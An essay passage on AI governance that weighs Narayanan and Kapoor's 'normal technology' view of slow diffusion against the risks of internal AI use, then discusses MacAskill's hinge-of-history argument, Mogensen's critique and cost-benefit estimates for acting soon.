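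In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that risks, like benefits, "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Several people or institutions can usually intervene before a new model causes a disaster. A hospital can decline to buy the product, an insurer can refuse to cover it, a regulator can restrict it, and an engineer can limit which systems it may operate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how fast capabilities grow, and they want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

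This answer is good for products that reach the public in the ordinary way. For example, when Waymo's cars had a fault, California kept them off its freeways within days or weeks. The answer is weaker for AI that a company uses on its own research. Such use is a form of deployment, but it involves no hospital, insurer or licensing office, so most of the points of control are missing. The answer is also weaker for criminal use, because criminals don't ask for approval.

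Slow diffusion can even add to the danger. A hacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to approve the software that would defend it. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because slowing down defences while attackers speed up would be a mistake. The signatories of the joint statement likewise generally favour the spread of AI through the economy, partly because defenders can use it too.

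Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI development. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they argue that restricting an activity before it has caused harm needs a stronger justification, especially when governments could invest in resilience instead. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, agrees that the burden of proof lies with those who say AI will be unlike every earlier technology. He also takes them to mean that preparing for superintelligence now would aim at the wrong targets. AI Futures Project rejects the idea that people shouldn't prepare for distant risks.

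The worry about wrong targets is reasonable for detailed rules about machines that nobody has built. It has less force against general measures such as independent audits, whistleblower protection and prompt reporting of what new models can do. In the joint statement, both sides support these measures and agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. Ohm thinks Narayanan and Kapoor should pay more attention to the power AI gives a few companies, a danger that internal use would make worse.

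In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He adds that he isn't very worried about AI that improves itself. Whether more worry is warranted depends largely on what happens inside a few companies.

### If the decisive period comes in 2070

A slower transition would give people more time to make each decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the belief of Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis, that a 24-hour deadline would have led the American government to take a much riskier course. If a century of change took forty years instead of ten, events would move 2.5 times as fast as normal rather than ten times, and the 13-day crisis would have lasted just over five days instead of 31 hours.

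If slow diffusion spread the changes over many decades, much of the urgency in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would disappear. Legislators could pass a law, see how it worked and amend it. There would be less need to agree now on the rights of digital minds or on who may claim resources in space, two questions that MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start on early. However, if the lag only postponed a fast decade until the 2070s, people would have more time to prepare but would still have to make decisions just as quickly once that decade began.

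Delay also raises the question of whether people alive now are the right ones to act. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that people today are very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. He defines a time's influence as the expected good that someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly, instead of investing them for later.

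His practical point is that a later decisive period strengthens the case for saving. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about sevenfold in forty years. If the decisive period comes in 2070, a dollar spent on it in 2030 would have to do about seven times as much good as a dollar spent in 2070 to match saving. The advantage of saving is smaller if prices and wages in the relevant work rise with the economy. If returns are one percentage point above economic growth, the saver's share of the world economy would grow only 1.5-fold over those forty years.

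People in 2070 should also know more. MacAskill asks whether an educated European in 1600 should have tried to improve the far future directly or passed their money on to us. That person might have believed in werewolves, had no modern science, and probably thought slavery natural. Passing the money on would have been better, and he expects our descendants to think the same of us. This argument applies well to AI, because people in 2070 could test the systems that today's researchers have to guess about.

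MacAskill also argues from probability. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. With only a hundred trillion people, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the person were that influential as if they were not, while a well-run medical trial with a barely significant result provides a factor of around three. He thinks people who believe they live at the hinge of history are more likely to be mistaken than right. A minister in ancient China made a similar claim about his own time when he urged his king to conquer the other states, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

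In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds a flaw in this calculation. MacAskill assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, but many people think this time is important because humanity may not survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive now are the last, the starting probability is at least one in 77,000, more than ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's lowest figure. That is still small, and raising it to one in ten would require evidence about 8,500 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.

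Mogensen's correction matters even more for a claim about centuries. If there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last, there is at least a 10% chance that no later century will be more important. Base rates therefore do little to refute the pivotal-century thesis, and the dispute again depends on how large the dangers are. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different correction, a starting probability that favours people who live early in history. MacAskill rejected it, partly because it would imply that the most influential people have very likely already lived.

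Mogensen also questions the argument from growing knowledge. Earlier people can affect everything that later people do, so it is odd to call them less influential. MacAskill avoids this by leaving investment out of his definition, but he doesn't clearly separate investment from direct influence. He counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet treats shaping a society's values through religion as a possible example of direct influence. Much of the current work on AI is similarly hard to classify. For example, a law passed in 2027 that set the pattern for the laws of 2070 could count as investment or as direct influence.

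MacAskill's position allows for a pivotal century. He concedes that today's unusually fast growth is a strong reason to think this period is influential, and that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. He later co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which puts the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above one half. That paper is compatible with his earlier position if enormous decisions will be made this century but people in the 2060s will be best placed to influence them.

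A forty-year lag would therefore favour training researchers, building institutions and saving money over trying to settle the details now. But nobody knows whether the lag will be that long, and money saved for use in 2070 would not help with a mistake made in 2032. If Kokotajlo is right that the point of no return may come before growth accelerates, slow diffusion is not a good enough reason to wait.

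There is also a case for acting soon that does not depend on the far future. Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of preventing one death. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If the danger falls within two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year to remove it. Spread over the 44 years from 2026 to 2070, the same sum is roughly 2.5% a year. Jones thinks $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. His simple calculation leaves out how much of the risk the money would remove, which was also the subject of Karnofsky's doubts about the influence premise.
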